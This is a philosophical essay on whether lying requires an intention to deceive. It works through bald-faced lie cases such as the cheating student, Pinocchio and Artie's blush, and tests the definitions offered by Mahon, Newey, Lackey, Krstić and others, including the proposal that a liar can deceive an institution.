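The smallest change is to say that a liar misleads her hearer about her own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws such a definition from Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). On this definition, you lie when you tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe that you believe it. Williams may not have held quite this view. *It’s not a lie if you’re not intending to be deceptive* (Schäfer 2024), a thesis on Lackey's work, quotes a passage in which Williams requires the liar to intend to deceive the hearer about the content of the assertion, which is much closer to the standard clause.

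The case of Maximilian shows why someone might want the change. Maximilian is a crime boss who assures a henchman he suspects of being an informant that there are no informants in his organisation. If his suspicion is right, the henchman knows the assurance is false, and Maximilian would be foolish to try to convince him otherwise. But the henchman doesn't know that Maximilian has found him out, and Maximilian wants to keep it that way. On the definition drawn from Williams, Maximilian is lying, which seems correct.

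The same definition gives a worse result for a confidence trick that Glen Newey describes. Sarah wants Andrew to buy shares in Cadbury, so she wants him to believe, falsely, that Kraft is about to bid for the company. Because Andrew distrusts her, she gets Charlie, whom Andrew trusts, to tell him that the bid is coming and that Sarah believes it isn't. Then she tells Andrew herself that the bid is coming, expecting him to think that she is trying to trick him but has accidentally told the truth. Sarah intends Andrew to believe what she says, but she doesn't intend him to think that she believes it. If lying requires that second intention, she isn't lying.

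Mahon's own definition, from 2008, counts both Maximilian and Sarah as liars. It requires a liar to intend her hearer to believe the statement, or to believe that she believes it, or both. Harry Frankfurt requires both intentions, so on his definition neither is lying. Mahon's definition seems better, at least if we want to count both as liars.

This doesn't help with the cheating student, though. Maximilian can deceive his henchman because they may both know that there is an informant without the henchman knowing that Maximilian knows. The dean knows that the student cheated and that he knows it too, since he could hardly have cheated without knowing it. He can't expect to mislead her about whether he believes his denial. Nor can he mislead her about whether he realises that she knows, because she knows that he realises it. Common knowledge includes every further step of this kind, so a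 deceptionist can't solve the problem by saying that the deceit concerns a more complicated belief about beliefs.

In real conversations, people often know less than this about what others know. Seierstad surely knew that not everything Saddam Hussein did was good, but a journalist in her place might well wonder whether her minder thought everything he did was good. If Takhlef wanted her to think he sincerely admired Saddam, he intended to deceive her about his beliefs, and on Mahon's definition he lied. Sorensen's version of the story rules this out because everyone in it knows that Takhlef is lying. So Mahon's definition probably accounts for some lies that look bald-faced to outsiders, but not for those that philosophers stipulate to be bald-faced.

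### A false belief about anything at all

On Newey's wider definition, a liar says something he believes false, either to another person or where he thinks another person can hear him, and intends that person to believe some falsehood. The falsehood doesn't have to be what he said or concern his beliefs about what he said. On this definition, the two men who invent a midnight pick-up for the FBI to overhear are lying to the agents.

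This gives deceptionists many more possible deceptions to point to. The student may be terrified and want the dean to think he is calm. The husband who says he slept in his office may want his wife to think he doesn't care whether she leaves him, when he does. Few people are completely honest about the impression they make on others, so someone looking for a hidden deceit will often find one.

A drawback of Newey's definition is that it makes any deception that uses an untruth a lie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose an American spy is posing as a Frenchman, and a sound engineer asks him to say something into a microphone. He says "The moon is made of cheese" in a French accent, not believing it but wanting the engineer to believe falsely that he is French. On Newey's definition he is lying. But he could have deceived the engineer just as well by saying that the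 moon is round, so it is hard to see how the falsity of his words makes him a liar.

This is also a problem if we use Newey's definition to explain the cheating student. Imagine two students who give the dean the same false denial for the same reason, but one is calm and the other is only pretending to be. If the pretence is the only deceit we can find, the definition implies that the nervous student lied about the exam and the calm one didn't, which is hard to believe. Carson's hard-boiled student, who enjoys the dean's knowing that he is guilty, is presumably calm, and in any case we can follow Keiser and stipulate that he doesn't want to deceive anyone about anything. Newey's definition therefore includes some people who don't seem to be lying, but still excludes Carson's student, whose case raised the difficulty.

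### Concealing information

Lackey (2013) gives up more of the traditional definition by accepting that people can lie without intending to deceive their hearers, but she still thinks lying involves deception. On her definition, a speaker lies exactly when they tell someone that *p*, think that *p* is false, and intend to be deceptive towards that person in saying so.

The requirement to be deceptive is weaker than a requirement to deceive. Schäfer explains it using Lackey's later book, *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). To *deceive* someone about whether *p*, in Lackey's sense, is to aim to give him a false belief about it. Aiming to conceal information from him about whether *p* is enough to be *deceptive*.

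Concealing information also differs from withholding it. Lackey imagines an owner trying to find a home for a puppy that isn't housebroken. If a prospective adopter visits and doesn't ask about this, and the owner doesn't mention it, she is only withholding the information. If she throws out the training pads before he arrives, she is concealing it, because she is acting to stop him from finding out.

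Lackey thinks her definition covers the standard cases. The student conceals what he knows about his wrongdoing by refusing to confess. A frightened witness conceals what he saw, which the court could have used to convict the defendant. She also discusses the slaves who each tell a knowledge-lie by claiming to be Spartacus. Her account fits this case well, because the Roman general Crassus doesn't know which man is Spartacus and the slaves are trying to keep him from finding out.

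It fits the student much less well. Fallis (2015) argues that bald-faced lies are not deceptive on any plausible notion of deception. That is understandable, since the student can't conceal the cheating from a dean who already knows about it.

The student does keep a confession from the dean, who won't punish him without one, but she doesn't need it to find anything out. His denial hides nothing more from her than silence would have, since silence would also have withheld the confession, and Lackey doesn't count withholding as deceptive.

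The witness is harder to classify than the student. In Carson's original story, there is plenty of evidence against the defendant, but the jurors may not know what the witness saw, and he may well be concealing it from them. Carson later added a video recording of the crime. If the recording shows the witness watching, the court knows what he saw, and he is in much the same position as the student. Mahon thinks neither the student nor the witness is lying, even on Lackey's definition.

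Lackey could say that the student is concealing something else, such as how he cheated or who helped him. But this would bring back Newey's problem. Suppose a reporter asks a hotel doorman whether a film star has left the building, and the doorman says, "She's gone to the moon." He believes this is false, and he is trying to conceal where the star is, but he isn't lying. Lackey can explain this if the concealed information has to be about *p* itself, because the doorman isn't hiding whether the star has gone to the moon. But that requirement would also mean that the student isn't lying, because he isn't hiding whether he cheated.

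She might answer that the doorman hasn't lied because a joke isn't really a statement. That would give the right result, but it would rule out the joke as a lie through the requirement to make a genuine statement, as non-deceptionist definitions do, and not through the requirement to be deceptive.

### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Lackey also argues that a definition of lying needs a condition about deception. Her main example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella believes in creationism because of her faith, but she admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it, and she thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she believes is false.

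According to Lackey, Stella is not lying. Yet Stella seems to satisfy Carson's, Sorensen's and Fallis's definitions, since she asserts something she believes false in a setting where people expect the truth. Lackey's own definition excludes her because she isn't trying to conceal anything. Stella thinks her religious beliefs are irrelevant to a biology lesson, and she would gladly tell the children about them if they asked.

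Lackey gives another example against Carson, who requires a liar to warrant the truth of what she says. Fran tells Sam, falsely, that Betty is cheating on him, but adds that she isn't promising or guaranteeing that it is true. She still seems to be lying. If so, Carson's requirement is too strong, and Fran's wish to mislead Sam may be part of why we call her a liar. A non-deceptionist can reply that Fran asserted that Betty was cheating even though she didn't guarantee it. This reply seems adequate, although it counts against explaining assertion as a kind of guarantee.

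Stella is a harder case, because it is difficult to deny that she asserts what she tells the class. But it is far from clear that she isn't lying. Schäfer notes that several scholars think she is, and argues that Lackey's own distinction between withholding and concealing implies the same. Lackey also accepts that Stella would be lying in a variant from Fallis, where she keeps quiet about her beliefs to avoid losing her job. It seems strange that whether she lied to the children about human evolution should depend on why she didn't mention her religion.

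Even if Stella isn't lying, her lack of any wish to deceive need not be the reason. Schäfer suggests that she may be speaking for the school and not for herself. The example would then show that non-deceptionists need to say more about *whose* assertion a speaker is making, but not that the student is hiding something from the dean.

### Would lying without deceit be wrong?

Lackey's other reason for linking lying to deception is moral. If lying doesn't have to involve deception, we can't accuse every liar of deliberately deceiving someone.

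Stokke points out that this is a problem for non-deceptionists only if some lies without deceit are wrong. Sorensen regards such lies as morally neutral, so he has nothing to explain. Stokke thinks the student acts wrongly, so he considers what else could make the act wrong.

Lying may be wrong in itself, as W. D. Ross held. If so, non-deceptionists lose nothing, because the wrongness of lying does not depend on deceit. Stokke would rather explain the wrongness by something we already object to on other grounds. That preference is reasonable, but it is not an argument that Ross was mistaken.

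Fallis suggests that many bald-faced lies manipulate people, though not by deceiving them. This would preserve much of the usual explanation of why lying is wrong, since philosophers often say that deceiving people is wrong because it manipulates them. Stokke objects that manipulation is normally understood as a form of deception, which distinguishes it from coercion. He doesn't think the student coerces the dean either, because she could still punish him and probably should.

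He seems right about coercion, but manipulation doesn't always require deceit. A man who sulks until his family gives in may be manipulating them even if they all see what he is doing. The student uses the dean's fear of lawsuits to get her to do something she knows she shouldn't. Calling this manipulative is at least as natural as calling it deceptive.

Another explanation appeals to harm. Shelly Kagan argues that most of us want honest and open relationships with other people, and that someone who lies to us frustrates this desire even if we see through the lie. If a person is worse off whenever her desires are frustrated, a bald-faced lie can harm her. Stokke replies that this depends on a controversial theory of well-being. It also comes close to saying that lying is wrong because people dislike it when others lie, without explaining why they dislike it.

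These difficulties lead Stokke to accept different explanations for different lies, with deceit explaining many of them. Lackey would prefer a single explanation, but it isn't clear that concealing information can provide it. Deceiving people is objectionable partly because they form false beliefs and then act on them. Concealing things from people is often harmless, as when we wrap presents or draw the curtains. When it is wrong, it is usually because they needed the information or had a right to it. The dean already has the information. Even if the student is deceptive in some thin sense, the dean is no worse informed as a result, and we would still have to mention the punishment he escapes to explain what he did wrong.

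### Pinocchio's nose

According to all these replies, there is something the speaker wants to keep the hearer from knowing. Krstić designed his tell-tale sign lies so that the speaker has no such aim.

In the Pinocchio story, the police know that his nose starts to grow as soon as he forms the intention to lie. Pinocchio knows that they know this, and they know that he does. The murderer Tony, who is hiding in the house, knows none of this. Pinocchio is afraid to give Tony away openly, so he denies that Tony is there. He wants the police to work out that Tony is there, that Pinocchio is lying about it, and that he is lying in order to let them know.

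Pinocchio wants the police to understand *why* he is lying, and he doesn't want them to have any false beliefs, even about his motives. His case therefore differs from that of a man whose brother-in-law always believes the opposite of what he says. To keep his brother-in-law off a dangerous road, the man tells him that it is safe. The brother-in-law comes to believe, correctly, that the road is dangerous, but only because he wrongly thinks the man is trying to trick him. Newey could count this as a lie, since it depends on a false belief about the man's motives.

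All the definitions discussed so far have trouble with Pinocchio's case. He doesn't want the police to believe his statement or to believe that he believes it, so he isn't lying by Mahon's definition. Nor does he want to conceal anything from them. Lackey could object that his nose reveals the truth and that his statement by itself is deceptive. Krstić replies that the dispute is about what a liar has to intend, and Pinocchio intended his statement and his nose together to inform the police.

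The example doesn't depend on magic. A suspect might believe the police when they tell him that their lie detector never makes mistakes. In the film *Knives Out*, a nurse vomits whenever she lies, and the detectives who question her know it. The sign doesn't have to be reliable. If Pinocchio's nose failed to grow, he would mislead the police, but he still wouldn't have intended to deceive them.

Tony weakens the example, however, because Pinocchio presumably wants him to overhear the denial and think that it has fooled the police. If so, Pinocchio intends to deceive Tony by saying something false, and Newey's definition covers people who are merely within earshot.

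Krstić discusses this problem using a similar story in which Artie blushes in place of Pinocchio. He argues that Artie isn't lying to Tony, because Tony knows where he is hiding and wants Artie to say that he isn't there. Similarly, an assistant who presents false figures to the board on his manager's orders lies to the board, not the manager. This is convincing as far as it goes, but Tony may still end up with a false belief about whether the police were fooled. Krstić admits that a deceptionist with a broad enough definition could use this.

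He therefore wrote the version set in Artie's bar, in which Tony has gone to Polly's house to hide the murder weapon. Artie suggests that the police talk to Tony, tells them where he went, and only then adds that Tony definitely did not commit the crime, hoping to blush as he says it. Tony can't hear the conversation, and Artie hopes that he will never learn of it. If Artie is lying, nobody in the story is a plausible victim of the lie.

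### Has Artie told the police the truth?

One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that Artie has told the police the truth indirectly. Krstić compares his case to the use of "a friend of Dorothy", a code for "gay" that gay people in Britain and the United States used when it was dangerous to speak openly. Grace tells Will, who also knows the code, that Bill is a friend of Dorothy. If Bill turns out not to be gay, Will may accuse Grace of lying, but he won't do so on the grounds that Bill doesn't know anyone called Dorothy. Grace is asserting that Bill is gay. Perhaps Artie similarly asserts that Tony is guilty by blushing while he says the opposite. Since he believes that Tony is guilty, he wouldn't be lying.

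Krstić answers that Grace takes responsibility for the claim that Bill is gay, but Artie doesn't take responsibility for the claim that Tony is a murderer. Artie relied on his blush because he was afraid to testify against Tony. If asked later what he had told the police, he could truthfully say that he had told them Tony was innocent. Krstić adds that Artie expects his blush to show that he *believes* the opposite of what he says, not that he *means* the opposite.

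This works better for Artie than for Pinocchio. Krstić contrasts a blush with a wink, which people already understand as a sign not to take the accompanying words seriously. Pinocchio and the police all know how his nose works, and know that the others know, so a growing nose might work rather like a wink. Artie has no such understanding with the police, who don't believe that he blushes only when he lies. But he thinks they know he does, and a deceptionist could say that how the situation looks to him is what matters.

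Even if we grant this, Artie's blush works differently from a wink. Someone who winks while claiming never to have touched a drop shows that he isn't putting the claim forward as true. Artie's plan requires the police to think that he *is* putting his claim forward as true, and lying. If they thought he was joking, they would have no reason to treat his blush as a sign of a lie. He may well be communicating the truth to them, but he does so by lying, just as someone can insult a person by lying to him. Readers may not all share this judgement about Artie. Krstić has also run surveys on such cases with Alex Wiegmann.

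A deceptionist could still insist that Artie doesn't assert what he says, because he isn't trying to give the police a reason to believe it. Krstić compares this to Freud's reply to a patient who denied that her dream revealed a wish for her husband's death. Freud said the wish was unconscious, so her denial proved nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, since followers of Grice have reasons for their account of assertion that have nothing to do with lying. But if the question is whether that account is correct, they can't use it to dismiss Artie's case.

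Krstić also describes a sincere speaker in much the same position as the innocent student whose dean won't believe him. In his telling, Jennifer Arangio, a junior official who has read the studies, tells Stephen Miller that refugees benefit the American economy more than they cost it, though she knows nothing she says will change his mind.

Krstić concludes that because Artie can lie without intending to deceive, the gambler who denies everything to his wife could be doing the same. That is possible, and if Artie is lying, deceptionists can no longer rule it out by definition. But the gambler has no blush to rely on and no wish to confess, and he may be hoping, against all the evidence, that his wife will believe him.

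## Is an institution or another listener the one deceived?

The cheating student can't mislead the dean about whether he cheated, and we can stipulate that he doesn't want to mislead her about anything else. But Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska propose that he deceives the university department she represents. On their view, Pentangeli likewise deceives the court, and Takhlef deceives the Information Ministry and the intelligence agency. These institutions don't know the truth even though everyone who works for them does.

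This proposal departs less from the traditional definition than Newey's or Lackey's, because it changes only whom the liar can intend to deceive. The student still wants the department to believe exactly what he says, that he didn't cheat.

### At least one hearer

The traditional definition requires the liar to intend to deceive the person she is talking to. Sorensen has a counterexample from the Second World War, when Britain's Ministry of Food announced that carrots improve night vision. As he tells it, the ministry was addressing the British public but intended to deceive only any Germans who were eavesdropping. So on the traditional definition it didn't lie, which seems wrong.

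Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska therefore remove the addressee from the definition. On their version, a speaker lies if and only if:

1. she expresses *p*;
2. she believes that *p* is false; and
3. she intends to deceive at least one hearer of her utterance into believing *p*.

The Germans were hearers, so by this definition the ministry lied. The two men who invent a midnight pick-up for the FBI to overhear are also lying. The spy who says in a French accent that the moon is made of cheese isn't lying, because he doesn't want anyone to believe that, though he would be lying by Newey's definition.

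The phrase "at least one hearer" is ambiguous. It could mean that there is a particular hearer whom the speaker intends to deceive, or that she intends to deceive some hearer or other, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading. A castaway who throws a message in a bottle into the sea intends somebody to read it, but he has no particular reader in mind. The definition uses the phrase in this *de dicto* sense.

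The difference matters for a politician who tells voters something that most of them know is false. He doesn't expect to fool those voters, but he assumes that a few gullible people are listening too. The traditional definition implies that he lies only to the gullible voters. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska think it more natural to say that he simply lies. If everyone who heard him in fact knew the truth, there was no gullible hearer to fool, but he still intended to fool one, so he still lied.

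This seems right, and a deceptionist could accept it without taking a view about institutions. It explains many public falsehoods that look bald-faced, because a speaker with a large audience can nearly always hope that someone will believe him.

A broadcaster may not need anyone to believe his lies, though. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of a paper by Konstantin Sonin, authoritarian regimes tell lies that their citizens can recognise as false because such lies may leave people disillusioned with political elites everywhere, and not only with the regime. A broadcaster who wanted only this result might want his audience to form an unfairly low opinion of foreign politicians, but that isn't the same as wanting them to believe what he says, as the revised definition requires. Real propagandists presumably hope to persuade some people as well, but a large audience doesn't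 guarantee that the speaker means to deceive anyone in it.

### Can an institution believe something?

The student speaks to only one person, so the revised definition helps with his case only if the department can be a hearer and have beliefs. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska give several reasons to think institutions have beliefs.

One argument that institutions have beliefs is that we talk as if they do. Journalists report what the CIA believes about North Korea's missiles, or that the police believe a suspect is in Kansas City. We also say that people lie to the tax office. Those who make this argument follow the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen in denying that such talk is merely metaphorical or shorthand for what the institution's members believe. Ordinary usage is weak evidence by itself, since people also say that the markets are nervous.

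A better reason comes from Philip Pettit's work on what he calls the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose a panel of three has to decide whether a student broke the exam rules. He did so only if he had notes with him and the rules forbade notes. The panel members disagree:

| Panel member | Did he have notes? | Did the rules forbid notes? | Did he break the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
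| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel clears him if it votes on the final question, but finds against him if it votes on the two earlier questions and draws the conclusion that follows, even though most of its members think he did nothing wrong. If there were three conditions and each of three members rejected a different one, the panel could find against a student whom *all* its members think innocent. So we can't always infer an institution's judgement from its members' opinions.

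This shows that an institution can reach a conclusion that everyone in it rejects. But the panel reaches its conclusion by combining its members' sincere answers to other questions. The department does nothing like this, since the dean has no sincere opinion that points towards the student's innocence.

Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska also appeal to how we explain what institutions do. According to Daniel Dennett, we attribute beliefs to something when we treat it as rational and explain its behaviour by what it wants and takes to be true. People design courts, intelligence agencies and departments to gather information and act on it for particular purposes, so we can often predict their decisions in this way. Pettit says, however, that institutional persons form views on only a restricted range of matters and have no perception, memory or degrees of belief.

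Other philosophers also treat groups as more than collections of individuals. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) tries to define what it is for a group to assert something or to lie. If a company can lie, it would be odd to insist that nobody can lie to one. So I don't deny outright that institutions can be deceived. The harder question is whether Carson's student deceives one.

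### From a denial to a belief in innocence

Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska describe the department's decision as a procedure:

1. The department's main goal is to avoid lawsuits. They take this to mean that it believes a student guilty, and treats him as guilty, only if he confesses. Otherwise it believes him innocent.
2. It therefore has to find out whether an accused student confesses.
3. It gives this job to the dean, who talks to the student.
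4. The student says "I didn't cheat", and the dean concludes that he hasn't confessed.
5. The department's policy turns this into a belief that he is innocent. What the dean personally thinks about his guilt makes no difference.

The student exploits this procedure, much as an ordinary liar exploits how her hearer reasons. He couldn't count on getting away with it if he didn't expect the department to conclude from the lack of a confession that he is innocent. On this account, going on record is addressing an institution, and the student's denial is a successful assertion because the department believes it, even though the dean doesn't.

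The court and the ministry are supposed to work similarly. The judge and jurors may know that the witness is lying, but the law doesn't let them convict the defendant on that basis alone. Takhlef's superiors know that he is insincere, but they would have to raise the alarm if he departed from the script.

### Is the department deceived or only manipulated?

In reply, *Bald-faced lying to institutions* (Krstić 2024) argues that people who tell genuine bald-faced lies to institutions intend to manipulate them without deceiving anyone. This assumes that manipulation doesn't have to involve deceit, a claim Krstić and Saville defended in a 2019 paper. Its abstract on PhilPeople mentions manipulation that uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it.

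A vending machine illustrates the difference. Someone who feeds it a metal disc instead of a coin fools it, in the limited sense that a machine can be fooled. Someone who finds that he can get two chocolate bars by pressing two buttons at once also gets something he shouldn't, but he doesn't use a false coin to do it.

Carson's student seems more like the person who presses two buttons. The department's procedure needs to establish whether he confessed, and the dean correctly concludes that he didn't. He would have deceived the department if he had confessed to the dean and then replaced her report with a forged one that recorded a denial, because the department would then have been wrong about whether he confessed.

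He would also have escaped punishment if he had said nothing, since silence isn't a confession. On the account above, the department would then have believed him innocent even though he never said he was. We could change the policy so that only an explicit denial protects him, but then the department would need to know whether he had denied cheating, and its belief that he had would also be correct.

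It's also doubtful that the department ends up believing the student is innocent. An insurance company may pay a claim because a trial would cost more, without believing that the claim is honest. The department's fear of lawsuits explains why it doesn't punish the student, whatever it believes about him. If it believed him innocent, it would have some reason to doubt the invigilator who reported him, and no reason to seat him at the front during the next exam. Carson doesn't say that the department acts as if it believed this.

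Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska could answer that they are considering only what the department does in cheating cases, where believing a student innocent may just be treating him as innocent. They cite Kirk Ludwig's view that when we say a corporation believes something, we mean that it will act as if that were true, given its official goals and whatever else it accepts. In this sense, perhaps the department does believe the student.

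But if that is all belief amounts to, deceiving the department is just getting it to treat him as innocent, and non-deceptionists never denied that he wants this. The intent-to-deceive clause also becomes less morally appealing. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska say that deceiving an institution is wrong because it can harm the people it serves. Other students may suffer when a cheat goes unpunished. Yet on their own analysis, the department's main goal was to avoid lawsuits, and it has done so. The harm comes from the policy and the student's willingness to exploit it, and we can explain it without attributing a false belief to anyone.

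Now suppose the dean writes in the department's file that the student cheated, that he denied it, and that the policy therefore rules out a penalty. The department includes him in its annual count of cheats, and he knows it will. The department thus treats him as guilty in every way except punishment, so it is hard to find any sense in which it believes him innocent. He still says "I didn't cheat", for the same reason as before, and he still seems to be lying.

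This supports the other half of Krstić's reply, that the argument covers only some of the people who tell bald-faced lies to institutions or large audiences. Some of them may intend to deceive someone, but a deceptionist needs this to be true of them all.

### The court and the ministry

Pentangeli's case suits the proposal better. A court is supposed to find out what happened, and it relies on witnesses to do so. Suppose the jurors have all learned from a newspaper that the witness saw the crime, but the judge has told them to consider only the evidence presented in court. If the witness denies seeing anything, the court may have to decide the case without a fact that every juror knows. So it is somewhat plausible that the witness has kept the *court* in the dark.

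Even so, it doesn't follow that the court believes him. A court that acquits a defendant finds that the prosecution hasn't proved its case, and it can do so while thinking that the defendant probably committed the crime. And in the version where a video shows the witness watching the crime, the court can have that video in evidence.

At one point Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska equate an institution's accepting a falsehood as true with its putting the falsehood on the record. That can't be right as a general rule. The Senate committee has both Pentangeli's earlier sworn statement and his denial on record. If recording a statement meant accepting it as true, the committee would accept both that he knew about Michael Corleone's crimes and that he didn't. Courts record what witnesses say partly so that they can decide later whom to believe.

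A deceptionist might do better to treat the institution as the hearer, adopt Lackey's definition, and say that the witness conceals information from the court. This would fit the newspaper case quite well. But it would mean giving up the requirement that the hearer believe what the speaker says, and it still wouldn't cover a court that has the video.

Takhlef's case raises a different problem. He says that everything Saddam Hussein did was good. For this to be a lie under the revised definition, he must intend the ministry or the intelligence agency to believe that everything Saddam did was good. But he needs them to keep treating him as loyal. If his colleagues have nothing to report, the ministry may form a false belief about Takhlef, but he hasn't given it a new belief about Saddam. The regime had its official view of Saddam long before Takhlef spoke to Seierstad, and would keep that view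 even if he were imprisoned for saying something else.

Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska could allow the intended deception to be about the speaker's own beliefs, as Mahon does. Takhlef would then be lying if he meant the ministry to think him sincere. This amendment seems sensible, though it gives up the advantage of keeping the content of the standard clause unchanged. It also requires the ministry to care whether he is sincere. A regime that everyone privately despises may care only that people say the right words, in which case he satisfies it without deceiving it about anything.

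### When nobody else is listening

People tell many bald-faced lies in private. The husband who claims to have slept in his office is talking to his wife at home, and Bob is talking to Ann about the lawn. None of the four represents an institution, and we can suppose that no one is eavesdropping.

Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska accept that a speaker who doesn't mean to deceive any person or institution isn't lying. They think we are much less inclined to call such a statement a lie than we are in the usual examples. They discuss a case, suggested by a referee, in which one country invades another and its representatives insist, to show their contempt for everyone, that the citizens invited the army in. If the representatives have even a slight hope of convincing somebody, such as a gullible foreigner or a supporter at home, they are lying. If they have no such hope, they are insulting people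 by asserting something.

They probably do have some such hope, as most propagandists do. But the answer is awkward in the husband's case. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska insist, against Harris, that he asserts that he slept in his office, and he certainly believes that this is false. If he has no hope of convincing his wife, they have to say that he insulted her with a false assertion but didn't lie. She would probably still call him a liar, even after learning that he never expected her to believe him.

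Artie's case does involve an institution, since he is talking to the police, but he isn't trying to deceive the police force any more than the individual officers. He may well want an official record of his denial, so that nobody can accuse him of informing on Tony. But in Krstić's story he also wants the police to pursue Tony for the murder, and his plan would fail if the force acted as though Tony were innocent. So even on Ludwig's undemanding account of what a corporation believes, Artie doesn't want the force to believe what he says.

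Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska think that the gambler and the drunk are irrationally trying to deceive the people in front of them, not a hidden institution. They say the same about a thief whom the police catch with his loot, and who somehow hopes they will believe him when he insists that it isn't stolen. This is plausible for someone who panics, but less so for the husband if he is calm and knows that his wife isn't fooled.

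## Can a speaker intend a deception that is impossible or only a side effect?

A thief who tells the police that the goods in his arms aren't stolen has no chance of convincing them. If he knows this, it isn't obvious that he can be trying to. Deceptionists who say that he is trying need an account of intention that lets someone intend what he knows he can't achieve. Others have extended intention to cover deceptions that a speaker foresees but doesn't aim at.

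### Trying to do what you think you can't

Stokke holds that a person intends to do something only if she believes she can do it. If he is right, bald-faced liars don't intend to deceive, because they believe they can't deceive anyone. The principle has some appeal. A man who knows he can't jump over his house may wish he could, but it's hard to see how he could intend to.

Harris thinks this is a rule about being rational, so someone can intend what her own beliefs rule out, but she is irrational if she does. He doesn't argue for this at length, though he notes that Michael Bratman, John Broome and Richard Holton have defended similar principles. He supports it by saying that it explains some odd behaviour. Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber imagine someone who shouts "Start, damn you!" at a car that won't start. She knows that cars don't have minds, but Harris thinks that for a moment she intends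 the car to obey her. He cites research in which people treated objects more like persons when the objects malfunctioned.

The car is a weak example because the shouting may not be a real order. People swear at tables after walking into them, and they presumably don't intend the tables to do anything. If the driver is only expressing frustration, she has no intention that could conflict with her beliefs.

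Harris's other examples are better. A child whose parents have just watched him hit his sister insists that he didn't, and an obviously drunk man insists that he hasn't been drinking (Stokke also discusses the drunk man). Harris thinks both intend to deceive although they believe they can't. Such people's behavior often supports him. A drunk may pronounce his words with great care and try to walk in a straight line, and a child may add that his sister fell over. These efforts would have little point if they weren't trying to be convincing.

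Harris also mentions that the child and the drunk may briefly come to believe their lies will work. In that case, even Stokke's principle allows them to intend to deceive. The same is true of a drunk who thinks he has one chance in fifty, since he doesn't believe success is impossible. So a deceptionist can probably explain most real lies of this kind without deciding whether anyone can intend the impossible. The dispute matters only for a speaker who is certain he will fail and tries anyway.

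### Why the student is different

The cheating student is certain that he won't convince the dean, but Harris doesn't think he is irrationally trying to. The student's plan is sensible because he wants to avoid punishment and correctly believes that he can avoid it by saying "I didn't cheat".

We usually attribute irrational aims to people only when we can't explain their behavior otherwise. The drunk gains nothing from his denial unless somebody believes it, so we naturally suppose that he wants somebody to. The student, however, gets what he wants whatever the dean believes. If we say that he is also trying to convince her, we make him seem less reasonable without explaining anything he does.

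Carson's hard-boiled student could have both aims, just as someone who buys a raffle ticket to support a school may also hope to win the prize. But we would expect some sign of this, such as an alibi or a hurt look when the dean seems doubtful, and the student gives none.

It would also be strange if people could tell such lies only when they weren't thinking clearly. Suppose the police stop the drunk in his car, and he tells an officer, against all the evidence, that he hasn't been drinking. The next morning he is sober and knows that nobody believed him. He also learns that he will keep his licence as long as he never admits to drinking, so he repeats the denial to the same officer in the same words. A deceptionist who relies on irrationality can count the drunken denial as a lie, but not the sober one. Yet the sober one seems at least as much of a lie.

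### Four deceptions that are easy to miss

In *Lying*, published in *Analysis*, Krstić (2023) looks for deceptions that are possible but easy to overlook. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, some lies only seem to lack an intention to deceive, because the usual analysis of deceptive lying isn't sophisticated enough. He thinks it leaves out four kinds of deceptive intention.

A person has an *oblique intention* when she foresees a result of her act and accepts it without aiming at it. Carson's frightened witness calls any deception a side effect of saving his life. If he foresees that some jurors will believe him and testifies anyway, he may obliquely intend to deceive them.

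A speaker may also deceive someone *about her own intentions*. A man does this when he tells his contrary brother-in-law that a dangerous road is safe, and we miss the deceit if we look only for a false belief about the road. This extension is narrower than Newey's definition, which accepts a false belief about anything.

A speaker may also intend to *sustain a false belief*. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that her late father gave up smoking, and when she asks her uncle, he says that her father stopped years ago. The uncle is surely being deceitful, because he wants her to go on believing this. Yet he might not seem to be trying to deceive her if deceiving people means causing them to have false beliefs, since she already has this one. The traditional definition of lying may not exclude him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the liar must intend the other person to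 believe the statement, which doesn't require her to start believing it.

Takhlef isn't sustaining a belief in this way, because the Information Ministry would have kept its official view of Saddam Hussein whatever he said to Seierstad.

Finally, a speaker may *take part in a deception with others*. Suppose three brothers agree to tell their grandmother that the family hasn't sold its farm. The youngest is a notorious fibber and doesn't expect her to take his word for anything. He repeats the story only because he promised his brothers he would. He is taking part in a plan to deceive her without relying on his own words to convince her, much as a lookout takes part in a burglary without stealing anything himself.

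Krstić expands the standard condition to include these intentions and calls the result (Lr). With all four extensions, the condition is roughly that a lie is deceptive if the speaker aims to have her hearer gain or keep a false belief, or knowingly accepts this outcome. The belief can be about what she says or about her intentions in saying it, and she can bring it about alone or with others.

A condition this wide covers many lies to people who don't already know the truth, but it doesn't cover the student. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him, she knows why he is denying it, she has no false belief for him to sustain, and he is acting alone. The condition also doesn't cover Artie, who hopes the police will see from his blush both that he is lying and why.

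Krstić uses the condition to separate lies that are intended to deceive from lies that aren't, and he thinks there are lies of both kinds. In *Can you lie without intending to deceive* (2019) and his 2021 paper about Artie, he argued that liars need not intend to deceive. In *Bald-faced lying to institutions*, he rejected the most recent attempt to find a deceived hearer for every bald-faced lie. Deceptionists can therefore use his treatment of the witness to remove one counterexample, but he doesn't think they can remove them all.

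### Is a foreseen deception an intended one?

Oblique intention is especially useful to deceptionists because it could cover so many lies. Sneddon (2021), in *Alternative motivation and lies*, presents a range of liars who have motives other than deceiving people, and concludes that lying without intending to be deceptive may well be common. Suppose a commuter bets a friend ten pounds that he can tell a stranger on the platform, with a straight face, that he is an airline pilot. He wins the bet whether or not she believes him, though he knows that she probably will. If foreseeing this is a way of intending it, he intends to deceive her after all.

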